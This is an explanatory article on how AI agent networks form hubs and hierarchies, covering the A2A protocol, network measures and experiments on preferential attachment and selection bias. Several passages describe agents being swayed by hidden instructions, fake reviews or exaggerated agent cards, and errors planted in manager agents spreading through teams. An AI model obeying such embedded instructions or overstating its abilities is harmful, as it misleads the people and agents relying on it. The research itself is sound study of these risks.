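# Emergent organizational structure in self-assembling networks of AI agents

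## What self-assembling agent networks are and how their structure is measured

A self-assembling agent network is a group of AI agents that work out among themselves which agents ask, instruct or depend on which others. If the same agents keep turning to one another over many tasks, they form a lasting pattern that nobody specified in advance, called the network's emergent structure. It may contain a hub, an agent with far more connections or requests than most others. It may also contain a coordinator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, whether or not anyone appointed it. Researchers take most of their measures from network science and many of their questions from the study of human organizations.

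An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans, acts on an outside tool or service, observes the result and repeats. When its current tools are not enough for the task, one action the agent can take is to query a source for references to other agents or tools, which it can use from the next round on. This step is called discovery, and it includes learning enough about the other agent to interact with it.

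### One request, from discovery to result

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose manager agent has to order an ingredient urgently. The example uses A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard for exchanges between agents. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

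The manager agent first checks the restaurant's stock through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a separate standard that connects agents to tools and data. It then looks for suppliers. A supplier's agent that uses A2A publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file at a fixed address on the supplier's own domain. The card gives the agent's name, a description, its skills, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The manager agent fetches several suppliers' cards, and their free text goes straight into its language model's context. The model uses this to choose, without human review, which suppliers to call, as Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards*. Selection therefore depends largely on what suppliers write about themselves. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) calls the sample requests on a card "closer to product copy than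 to documentation".

The next step is delegation, in which one agent hands another a task or the right to decide something. The manager agent sends a message with the order. The supplier's agent can answer at once or open a task with its own identifier. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists the states that such a task moves through. After "submitted" and "working", the task may pause because the supplier needs more information or a credential. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. If the ingredient has run out, the supplier's agent would naturally propose a substitute during a pause.

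Now suppose the supplier has no van free, so its agent passes the delivery on to a courier's agent. The supplier's agent becomes the client in a second exchange of the same form. The results, which A2A calls artifacts, go back from the courier's agent to the supplier's agent, and then to the restaurant's agent.

The manager agent may never learn that the courier's agent exists, because A2A treats other agents as opaque. A client receives another agent's card, a task identifier and a series of states, but cannot see that agent's tools, memory or plan. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes this as an advantage for work between companies, since each stays free to run its own agents as it chooses. It also makes the network harder to map. Each participant's records show only its immediate neighbors, so a full map requires logs from several owners or from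 a platform that carries all the traffic.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into parts, because delegation also assigns responsibility and authority. For example, the supplier's agent may have received the right to choose the substitute or to spend up to a set amount. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a way to track such rights, in which an agent can pass on a portion of the rights it holds and one type of delegation caps the length of the chain. The chain from the restaurant's owner to the manager agent, the supplier's agent and then the courier's agent has three links, so a cap of two would have stopped the supplier's agent from bringing in the courier.

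### How agents find one another in 2026

A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, and version 1.0.1 was current in November. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, counts more than 150 supporting organizations and names systems in production. Huawei, for example, uses A2A to let its phone assistant, Celia, hand long-running tasks to the agents inside individual apps. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms also support the protocol.

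The open web appears to have far fewer agents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an undated directory page, lists 421 software providers that serve a card, of which 258 conform to version 1.0 of the standard. Neither count covers agents on companies' internal networks, where much of the production use may well be, and neither shows whether the agents behind the cards get any requests. Still, these figures suggest that the plan for an internet where agents routinely hire unfamiliar agents is mostly unrealized.

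A client must already have an agent's domain before it can fetch the agent's card. A2A does not define a standard way to search for agents, but people or agents can search for them by capability in catalogs called registries. Google's registry became generally available on June 18, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026), and Amazon's on August 31. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that Microsoft also has one. AWS (2026) describes Amazon's registry as a private catalog for one organization, with an approval process for new entries. It can detect agents running on Amazon's own agent-hosting service and list them automatically.

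Many links between agents are still set up by hand. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) write in the *ARD Specification* that the prevailing model requires users or developers to install or hardcode each agent before use. Their proposal, Agentic Resource Discovery, would let agents query a search service during a task, and GitHub and Hugging Face already have early implementations. The search service could draw on signals that a card lacks, such as past usage. Ranking by past usage could lead to preferential attachment, the tendency of agents that already have many links to attract more. A Microsoft engineer quoted in July by InfoQ (2026) expects many such services, each with its own index and ranking method, so an agent at the top of one list could be missing from another.

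Agents that can write to the same place don't need cards or registries. One agent leaves a request in a shared file or on a message board, as agents did in an OpenAI test in July 2026, and another picks it up. These channels are easy to overlook in an inventory of protocols because any storage that two agents can read and write will work.

### Designed teams and self-assembling ones

In a designed team of AI agents, a person sets the roles and the links between agents before work starts. ChatDev, a system that writes software, is a standard example. Its builders gave each agent an engineering role and arranged the roles in a pipeline. In a fully self-assembling network, the agents would choose their own roles and links.

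Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested several arrangements between these extremes, and four of them show how gradual the transition is. In the most centralized, one agent analyzes the task and assigns a role to every other agent. In the second, the experimenter fixes only the order in which agents act, and each agent reads the finished work of those before it, then picks its own role or skips the task. In the third, all agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide after seeing one another's announcements. In the last, all agents decide at the same time, with only a shared record of roles from earlier tasks to guide them. Even in this arrangement, the experimenter chose the agents, the tasks and the channel.

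Someone may also have fixed which agents can be found, not just their roles. Jimenez and colleagues describe five cases, ranging from closed to open. In the most closed, a provider ships an application with a bundled set of agents. In the middle three, a local administrator controls the set, an agent looks up one known partner by its domain, or a consortium of organizations opens its listings to its members. In the most open, an agent searches the whole internet, and any agent it finds may refer it to others, so the set of agents it can reach grows while the task is running.

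Most systems are somewhere in the middle on both counts. For example, a company with a private registry approves which agents appear in it, but may let those agents choose which others to call. The company then designs the network's membership, while the traffic within it, including any hub that forms, can be emergent.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, make the same distinction for whole markets, between agent economies that people build on purpose and those that arise as a side effect of adoption. They expected the second kind unless something changed. The small number of public cards a year later doesn't refute them, but it suggests that such an economy has so far grown more inside platforms and companies than between strangers.

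### Being visible, being busy and having authority

An agent is visible if others can easily find it, for example because a search service ranks it highly. It is busy if it receives many requests. It has authority if others follow its assignments, vetoes or decisions. People often confuse these properties because the person everyone in a human office knows and goes to with requests is frequently the boss.

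An agent's authority can easily be out of proportion to its visibility and the number of requests it receives. In an example from *Virtual Agent Economies*, robot A offers to pay robot B for doing a job near B. Before accepting, B pays an online agent, C, which has a wider view of where other agents are, for information on whether the price is fair. If every robot in a city consulted C in this way, C would be visible and very busy, but B could still ignore its advice. An agent with the sole right to release payments, by contrast, might appear in no directory and receive two requests a week, yet have full authority over payments.

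### Four measures and a worked example

In an example network of seven agents, five senders each send a request to an agent H, which passes some of these requests on to a specialist, S. A diagram of the network has one arrow from each agent to any agent it sends requests to, regardless of how many it sends, and leaves out the results that flow back. The diagram therefore has six arrows, five into H and one from H to S.

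In-degree is the number of links that arrive at an agent. H has an in-degree of 5, S has 1 and the senders have 0.

Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between other agents. Each of the five senders can reach S only in two steps, through H, so H has a betweenness of 5 and every other agent has 0. Network software often divides this by the number of ordered pairs among the other agents, here 6 × 5 = 30, which turns the 5 into 0.17. An agent can therefore have a low value even when every sender depends on it to reach S. Betweenness is also calculated from the links alone, so H would still score 5 if it forwarded only two of the five requests.

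The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all agents have the same amount towards 1 when one agent has everything. To get it for in-degree, add up the differences between all pairs of agents, then divide by the number of agents times the total in-degree:

- each of the five senders differs from H by 5, which makes 25
- each sender differs from S by 1, which makes 5
- H differs from S by 4, and the senders do not differ from one another
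- the sum is 34, and 34 / (7 × 6) = 0.81

That is close to the maximum, which for seven agents is 6/7, or 0.86. The Gini coefficient also depends heavily on which agents are counted. If the five senders are excluded because they receive no requests, the same network's coefficient falls to 0.33. Published values from two studies are comparable only if both treated such agents the same way.

Hierarchy depth is the length of the longest chain of dependence or delegation. Here that chain runs from a sender to H to S, so the depth is two links, or three if you count layers of agents. Dochkina measures depth similarly, as the longest chain of dependencies between agents in a run.

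The four figures don't show whether any agent must obey H. H could be a translation service that the senders use because it is good and could stop using at any time, while S takes H's overflow when it has time. H could also be an agent that approves spending, in which case no sender can buy anything without its consent, and S carries out whatever H sends. The drawing and all four figures are the same in both cases, but H governs the other six agents only in the second.

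To tell the two apart, an observer needs to know what happens when agents disagree. The observer can check who holds the credentials and whose consent the software requires. A2A also has a state for rejected tasks, so an observer could use a log to check whether S ever turns H down and what follows if it does. The reasons behind an outcome matter too, because a count of idle agents doesn't distinguish those that were excluded from those that withdrew. In one of Dochkina's comparisons, agents sat out tasks under both the centralized and the fixed-order arrangements. The coordinator had excluded all of them in the centralized arrangement, but a good share had chosen to withdraw in the fixed-order one.

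Obedience is unreliable evidence of authority among language models. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero borrow the idea of a zone of indifference from organization theory, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without much thought once it has accepted an authority. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone in present AI systems, and that a model complies with any request within them. They also warn that an agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, whether it comes from a person or another agent. If S would do the same for any of the five senders, its compliance with H does not show that H holds a special position. A better test is a conflict in which H asks S for one thing, a sender asks for the opposite, and S can do only one of them.

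## How a few agents come to receive most of the requests

A hub can form in a network whose members all start out equal, just because newcomers favor partners who already have many links. An early lead attracts more links, which extend the lead. Researchers call this cumulative advantage. The mathematics dates to 1925, when the statistician Udny Yule used it to explain why a few genera contain so many species. Since 2023, several groups have tested whether language models behave as the theory predicts.

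### The proportional rule

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon built on Yule's work to explain why a few words make up so much of any text. In Simon's model, a text grows word by word, and occasionally the next word is new. Otherwise it repeats an earlier one, and a word that has appeared ten times is ten times as likely to be repeated as a word that has appeared once. Simon argued that the same process could explain the distribution of city sizes and incomes.

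Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, applied the idea to citations between scientific papers in 1976. A new paper has no citations, so under a strictly proportional rule it would never get any. Price avoided this problem by counting a paper's publication as its first citation.

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert built a model of a growing network on the same principle and named the mechanism preferential attachment. Newcomers join one at a time, and each makes m links to existing members. The chance that a link goes to agent i is

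k_i / (k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n)

where k_i is the number of links that agent i already has, whichever side started them.

The rule strongly favors early arrivals. After t newcomers, the network has about mt links, and the agents' link counts add up to about 2mt because each link has two ends. An agent with k links can therefore expect about m × k/(2mt), or k/(2t), new links from the next newcomer's m links. Solving this growth equation shows that an agent that joined at time s has about m√(t/s) links at time t. After 10,000 arrivals, the agent that came 100th has about ten times as many links as the newest one. These are averages, and an agent that gains extra links early by chance can keep its lead, as in a Pólya urn, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same color.

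The share of agents with at least k links is about (m/k)², so doubling k cuts the share to a quarter. This is a power law, and networks that follow one are called scale-free. The share with exactly k links falls as k⁻³, so the model's exponent is 3. A smaller exponent would mean more agents with very high link counts.

### Runaway leaders and abler latecomers

Pavel Krapivsky and Sidney Redner studied networks in which attraction is proportional to k, the number of links an agent already has, raised to some power. If the power is below 1, the largest hubs stay much smaller than they do when attraction is proportional to k itself. If it is above 1, a single agent ends up linked to nearly all the others.

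Suppose that five agents have 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 links, and a newcomer picks one of them. The leader's chance depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Weights of the five agents | Leader's chance | Leader's next chance if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 17% |
| Links plus a bonus of 5 | 10, 7, 6, 6, 6 | 29% | 26% |
| Proportional to links | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Links squared | 25, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 78% | 82% |
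| Always the most linked | all weight on the leader | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts the newcomer as a sixth agent with one link. Under the squared rule, each link the leader gains improves its chance of gaining the next, which is how it ends up with most of the links. With the bonus, the leader's chance falls even when it gains a link, because every newcomer also gets a bonus. A registry that guaranteed each new agent some exposure would have a similar effect.

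None of these rules accounts for an agent's ability. Ginestra Bianconi and Barabási added ability in 2001 by multiplying each agent's link count by a fitness value. If the agent with 2 links is three times as able as the others, its weight is 6 against the leader's 5, and its chance is 43% against 36%. A latecomer can then overtake an older agent, so a hub's link count alone doesn't show whether the agent was better or just earlier.

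### Language models choosing their links

In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024 preprint; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Papachristou and Yuan grew networks of 200 agents by adding one agent at a time. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each new agent saw a list of the existing members and their neighbors, and chose whom to link to. All four models chose the best-connected members more often than they would have by chance, and GPT-3.5 had the weakest preference for them.

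The resulting link counts were compatible with a power law, but that is weak evidence in a network of 200 nodes. The fitted exponents are also hard to use because Papachristou and Yuan interpret them inconsistently. They treat a larger exponent as a sign of stronger hubs when they compare models, but as a sign of a more even network when they describe a prompt that is set in a school. Only the second interpretation fits the formula.

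In another version of the experiment, newcomers saw only how many links each member had. With all the models, new links then went only to the members that already had the most, and the networks became star-like.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, grew larger networks, of 1,500 agents, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. In their base case, each newcomer saw the link counts of 10 or 50 randomly chosen members and chose 2 or 5 to link to. They compared the results with networks simulated under simple rules, averaging over 30 repetitions. The language models' networks resembled those built by always picking the most-linked members more closely than those built by the proportional rule, especially when newcomers saw 50 members. This resemblance was strongest for Gemini.

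Even so, no agent could receive all the links, because an agent can be chosen only when it is on the list. Once the network has 1,500 members, each appears on only 3.3% of lists of 50 and 0.7% of lists of 10. In a real network, how a search service fills its lists may therefore matter as much as how agents choose from them. A service that put the same popular agent on every list would remove this limit.

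Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't fit a power-law exponent. They note that confirming a power law typically takes far larger networks, such as ones with millions of nodes, which is one reason for the interest in the agent platform Moltbook. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) also reports preferential attachment, and distinguishes cases where the stronger agents become central from cases where they don't.

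The third experiment has a different design and can't settle the question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system*, ran 64 agents on DeepSeek-R1 in nine runs of 150 rounds each. The work is aimed at edge computing, where services run on devices close to their users. Each agent had a profile, a team, a memory and some initial relationships, partly fixed and partly random. After each interaction, the model could raise or lower the strength of a relationship by up to 3 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

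Chen and colleagues found that larger teams had weaker internal ties, that agents with a common partner tended to link up, and that most agents returned the attention they received. The researchers did not fit a distribution to the link counts. They compared the networks with randomly rewired versions in which each agent kept its number of links, so the analysis doesn't explain why some agents were more popular than others. If anything, the patterns they found work against a single hub. Once two of a hub's partners link directly, they no longer need the hub to reach each other, and its betweenness falls.

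### Does showing the link counts produce the hub?

The most direct test is an older one. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 agents join a network one by one and choose from a list of all existing members in random order. The members had random three-character names. De Marzo and colleagues either showed or hid the link counts, and either left the names alone or reshuffled them before every choice:

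| | Link counts shown | Link counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names fixed | A handful of agents take almost all links | A few agents get many links, whatever their age |
| Names reshuffled | Close to a power law, with older agents ahead | Fairly even, as with random choice |

When names were reshuffled, showing the counts produced clear hubs, while the network was nearly random without them. But hubs also formed without the counts when names stayed fixed, because GPT-3.5 tended to choose agents whose names contained certain letter combinations.

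In the network with visible counts and reshuffled names, the fitted exponent was 1.93. De Marzo and colleagues take this as evidence of the proportional rule, and their reconstruction of the choice probabilities supports that interpretation. But the basic Barabási–Albert model gives an exponent of 3, so the network was more concentrated than the proportional rule alone would make it.

It is hard to generalize from any of these list experiments because the newcomer has no job to do and no way to find out who is good at anything. If the candidates differ only by a number, choosing the highest is weak evidence of a preference for popularity. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert raise this possibility, and their later runs support it. When they added one attribute, such as age or political orientation, to each member's entry, the models no longer always chose the most linked member and often chose members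 similar to the newcomer.

Papachristou and Yuan's work on real networks supports the same conclusion. They removed one tie from each of many people, then asked a model to choose a new contact for that person from 5 or 15 candidates, given the candidates' profiles and neighbors. They used the choices to estimate how strongly link counts, similarity and shared contacts each mattered. The estimate for link counts corresponds only roughly to the power in Krapivsky and Redner's rule, because the researchers rescaled the data first. In three college Facebook networks, this estimate was between 0.18 and 0.46 for the five models tested, far below the level at which one agent takes over. Similarity mattered more than link counts in every case.

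In a company's network of calls and texts, however, the estimate ranged from 0.42 to 1.38 and was above 1 for three of the five models. The models there also preferred contacts of the other rank, which Papachristou and Yuan interpret as employees seeking out managers. A network of agents that exchange work seems more like the company's than the college's, so runaway hubs remain a real possibility.

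An A2A agent card has no field for popularity, so agents that choose from cards alone don't see link counts. Link counts may still affect their choices if a search service ranks agents by past usage. Popularity can also build up around pieces of work. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded over 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents that solved tasks together. Intermediate results that drew early responses later drew disproportionately more, and the effect grew with group size. A small set of agents did much of the reasoning. The researchers set the communication layout, which in some runs was a star or a tree, so part of this concentration may come from the layout.

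### Reply speed, list position and wording

An agent with a real task can choose on grounds other than popularity, and some of these have little to do with quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In the tests for bias, faster offers had a large advantage. Customers' agents took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

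Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, but in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, their own figures are 60% against 13%, a smaller but still large advantage of about 4.5-fold. The restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient will therefore usually order from the supplier whose agent answers first, even if a better offer arrives moments later.

Whether this creates lasting hubs depends on capacity. A supplier that gets most of the orders may become slower to reply and lose its advantage, which would spread the work out again. A software agent doesn't have this limit if its owner can use the proceeds to rent more servers. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because its agents didn't learn from one purchase to the next.

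Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. When the search returned 100 results instead of 3, customers' total benefit in the restaurant market fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

List position had little effect on the stronger models in this market. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, while the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third-listed restaurant 57% of the time and the third-listed contractor 67% of the time. But *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found strong position effects in seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models had to pick a tool from a list without asking questions first, which the market's agents could do. That may explain the difference, and if so, position matters most when agents choose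 without a conversation.

Blankenstein and colleagues gave each of seven models 1,000 requests, such as a question about the weather, and for each request a list of five real online tools that could all handle it. They repeated every request five times with the list rotated, so that each tool came first once. They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If one tool gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, the bias is 0.4, and the maximum with five tools is 0.8. Bias towards particular tools averaged between 0.25 and 0.37 across the models. Bias towards list positions ranged more widely, from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

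Shuffling the list corrects for a tool's position, but not for the preference for particular tools. The best predictor of that preference was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request, although all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. When Blankenstein and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, about a third of Gemini's choices changed. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih et al., 2025) found that some edits to a description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often.

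These were tools, but an agent choosing among A2A cards also has to rely on descriptions written by the candidates' owners. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that this rewards exaggeration, since agents that overstate their abilities attract more work. If so, the most dishonest agents could become the hubs. Stronger models may resist cruder attempts at manipulation. In the simulated market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions, while GPT-4o and two small open models were often swayed by them.

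### From one agent's habit to a network's hub

Agents can also come to favor a partner through their own experience. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent saw its full record with both. In 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it. In many runs, they settled on the less accurate peer.

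A few trials are far from enough to show which peer is better here. If the agent tries each peer once, the worse one looks better 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), the better one looks better 30% of the time, and they tie half the time. A standard algorithm that rates less-tested options optimistically mostly found the better peer.

This kind of loyalty needn't produce a hub. If a hundred agents each settle on a partner through their own early luck, they will choose different partners, and the network will consist of many steady pairs. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, where 50 agents could contact anyone they liked, with no list of candidates and no task. In all ten runs, nearly everyone was in contact during the first hours, but after 65 hours the connected core of the network had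 shrunk to a few pairs. Two agents that had been in touch for seven hours in a row had about a 90% chance of staying in touch for the next hour. These agents had no work to hand out, though, so they had no reason to seek out a specialist.

A hub forms when many agents choose the same provider, which is likely when they run on the same model or similar ones. Blankenstein and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model mostly favored the same tools. If agents first choose a provider because of such a shared preference and then keep using it, that provider could get most of the requests even if no agent sees how popular it is.

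Training could strengthen the shared preference. When Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen3 model on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one tool, the tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Most of the gain came in the first third of the training, and the tool never came close to dominating. Popular tools presumably get more mentions in the text that developers train new models on, so a lead among today's agents could carry over to their successors.

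## When the most central agents are not the most capable

If many agents rely on the same few partners, the quality of the network's work depends on how good those partners are. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (July 2026), Yiming Zhang and Vikram Krishnamurthy grew networks from two types of agent and checked which type became central. They call the result a meritocracy if the stronger type did. If a weaker or equally capable type did, they call it a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep some groups of people out of top jobs.

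This is a broad use of the term "glass ceiling". *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks* proposed a formal definition for networks and a model in which the effect occurs only when there is a minority, a preference for one's own kind, and preferential attachment. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's two types are about equal in number, so their effect must have a different cause.

### How the network grows

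The two types, R and B, differ in their language model, in the role their instructions give them, or in both. A run starts with two unconnected agents of each type and lasts 100 steps. At each step, a program called the administrator draws one of three events:

- a new agent joins and offers to collaborate with existing agents (25% of steps)
- a new agent joins and existing agents make offers to it (25%)
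- existing agents make offers to one another (50%)

Each new agent is equally likely to be R or B. Only half the steps add an agent, so a run ends with about 54 agents, not the 100 mentioned in the abstract.

Each event consists of three offers. The agent making an offer, the source, writes a paragraph to persuade another agent, the target. The target reads this pitch along with the source's evidence, role and model name. It then rejects the offer or sets the link's weight in three resources: tokens of text (up to 100), extra rounds of exchange (up to 3) and reasoning effort (up to 3). It can grant at most what the source asked for. The administrator then rescales the weights so that every step adds exactly one unit of each resource. Three acceptances with low weights therefore add as much communication to the network as three with high weights.

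Information flows from source to target, so if an agent has a lot of outgoing communication, other agents have agreed to listen to it. The links run in the opposite direction in a network of requests.

The administrator also decides who meets whom. It picks a type first, then a random agent of that type. When it picks a target, the probability of type R is

(R's incoming communication + 1.5 × number of R agents) / (all incoming communication + 1.5 × number of agents)

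The same rule applies to sources, but using outgoing communication. The rules therefore build in preferential attachment for types of agent but not for individual agents. If R agents have received most of the communication so far, they will get more offers as a group, but an R agent that has received a lot gets no more offers than one that has received little.

The agents work on two tasks. In the first, they answer questions about passages of fiction, with each agent holding one of five snippets. The questions come from *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025), which studied how hallucinations, or confident false statements, spread through a network of 100 models. In the second, the agents debate questions such as whether language apps can make a learner fluent.

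Each question is supposed to require more than one snippet, but one is enough to answer the example that Zhang and Krishnamurthy print. It asks which place a trader praised as the home of the northern fur trade, and a single snippet contains both the name and the full description. For a question like that, the best agent to consult is the one that holds the right snippet, whatever model it runs on.

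### The equation and its fixed point

The mean-field model, an equation for average behavior in place of each agent's, tracks a list of six numbers, Θ. These are type R's shares of all incoming and all outgoing communication, for each of the three resources. Since every step adds one unit, each share is a running average:

Θ(t+1) = Θ(t) + [Δ(t+1) − Θ(t)] / (t+1)

Here Δ is the part of the new unit that went to R. If R has sent 60% of all tokens after nine steps and sends every token in the tenth, its share rises by 40/10 = 4 points, to 64%. The same event at step 100 would add only 0.4 points.

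The model replaces Δ with its expected value, F(Θ), which depends on R's past share, Θ, because that share affects how often the administrator picks R. The share rises when F(Θ) is above Θ and falls when F(Θ) is below Θ. It settles at a fixed point, where Θ* = F(Θ*).

It helps to work this out for agents that treat both types alike. With the experiments' settings, a type whose share is θ gets picked with a probability of about 0.8θ + 0.1 in the long run. For incoming communication, a quarter of steps go to newcomers, who are R half the time, and the other three quarters follow the administrator's picks:

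F(θ) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.8θ + 0.1) = 0.6θ + 0.2

The fixed point is 0.5. If R reached 70%, it would receive only 62% of the next unit on average, so its share would drift back towards half. F is a contraction here, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most a fixed factor below 1, in this case 0.6.

The drift is slow, though. By the same equation, a chance 10-point lead at step 10 would still be nearly 4 points at step 100. A gap in a single 100-step run could therefore come from chance in its first few steps, which is a good reason to average over many runs.

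Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that the shares converge to a single fixed point with probability 1. The proof assumes that each step's contribution is bounded, that its expected value depends only on the current shares, and that the averaged equation has one equilibrium that attracts every starting point. The last assumption already guarantees convergence in the averaged equation. The theorem adds that the randomness of individual steps doesn't stop the network from converging too.

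The paper's appendix gives a sufficient condition for a contraction, which would guarantee the single equilibrium. With the experiments' settings, this condition is 1.6 × μ̄ < 1, where μ̄ is an upper bound on the average contribution from one type to another. Every step adds a full unit, so these contributions average 1 and μ̄ must be at least 1. The experiments therefore don't meet the condition.

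A single equilibrium is therefore an assumption whenever agents treat the types differently. The networks may still have only one, because the condition is stricter than necessary, as the equal-treatment case shows. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) also uses a mean-field analysis and finds competing equilibria in some other populations of language models, so the outcome depends on where the population starts.

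### How well the equation predicted the simulations

Applying the equation to real agents requires knowing how much weight each type gives to the other type and to its own. Zhang and Krishnamurthy trained a small model to estimate this from recorded decisions. Its form is modeled on cross-attention, an operation inside many language models that scores how well one piece of text matches another. This is only an analogy, because the small model works on text representations from a separate encoder and has no access to the agents' own attention. Only the averages for the four pairings of types enter the equation, so averaging the recorded weights might have worked as well.

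They then compared the equation's predictions with 50 simulations of 100 steps for each of two model pairs:

| Model pair | Mean squared relative error | Square root of that | Mean absolute relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 10.36% | 32% | 9.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 13.23% | 36% | 10.99% |

On average, the prediction misses by about a tenth of the true share, for example 54% or 66% when the true share is 60%. The root-mean-square errors are much larger than the mean absolute errors, so some misses must have been large. Many of these may come from the first steps, when shares swing widely and can be close to zero.

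The test's main weakness is that it has no baseline. If the true share is 55%, someone who always guesses 50% is off by only 9%. The equation's errors are about that size, so the test doesn't show that the equation predicts better than assuming both types will end up with equal shares.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also report that the errors are almost uncorrelated over time, with an average correlation of at most 0.13, and take this as a sign that the equation misses nothing systematic. Such a low correlation is hard to explain, because a running average barely changes between step 60 and step 61, so an error at one step should still be there at the next.

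### Strong models and favored roles

The experiments measure influence as a type's outgoing communication divided by its incoming communication. In pairs from the same family, the stronger model usually had the higher ratio. This was true of GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B against Llama 3.1 8B, though the size of the gap varied with the task and the pair. Proprietary models also generally had higher ratios than open ones. But the open models in those comparisons included a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 8 billion, so this may be another effect of size.

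Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave all agents the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and varied only their roles. Explainers generally gained more influence than Verifiers, Comprehensive Analysts more than Selective Analysts, and, in debates, Proponents more than Opponents. The same held when all agents ran on a GPT model.

In one experiment, the disadvantaged roles (Verifiers, Selective Analysts and Opponents) ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, while their counterparts ran on a weaker Gemini model. The agents on the weaker model were still typically more central, even though the targets could see which model each source ran on.

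### Where errors start, and damping the favored role

To see how errors spread, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. Hallucinations that started with central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those that started at the edge often stayed there. Correct evidence also traveled further when it started at the center.

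The comparison is unclear, because the text contrasts central with peripheral starting points, while the figure's caption contrasts networks where prominence matches ability with networks where it doesn't. If every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, as the caption also states, "ability" can't mean having a stronger model.

Teams with a fixed layout provide better evidence for the effect of position. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted errors in two frameworks where a manager sits between the workers. In CrewAI, an error planted in the manager infected agents at 6.29 times the rate of one planted in a worker. In LangGraph, the manager's error reached the whole system.

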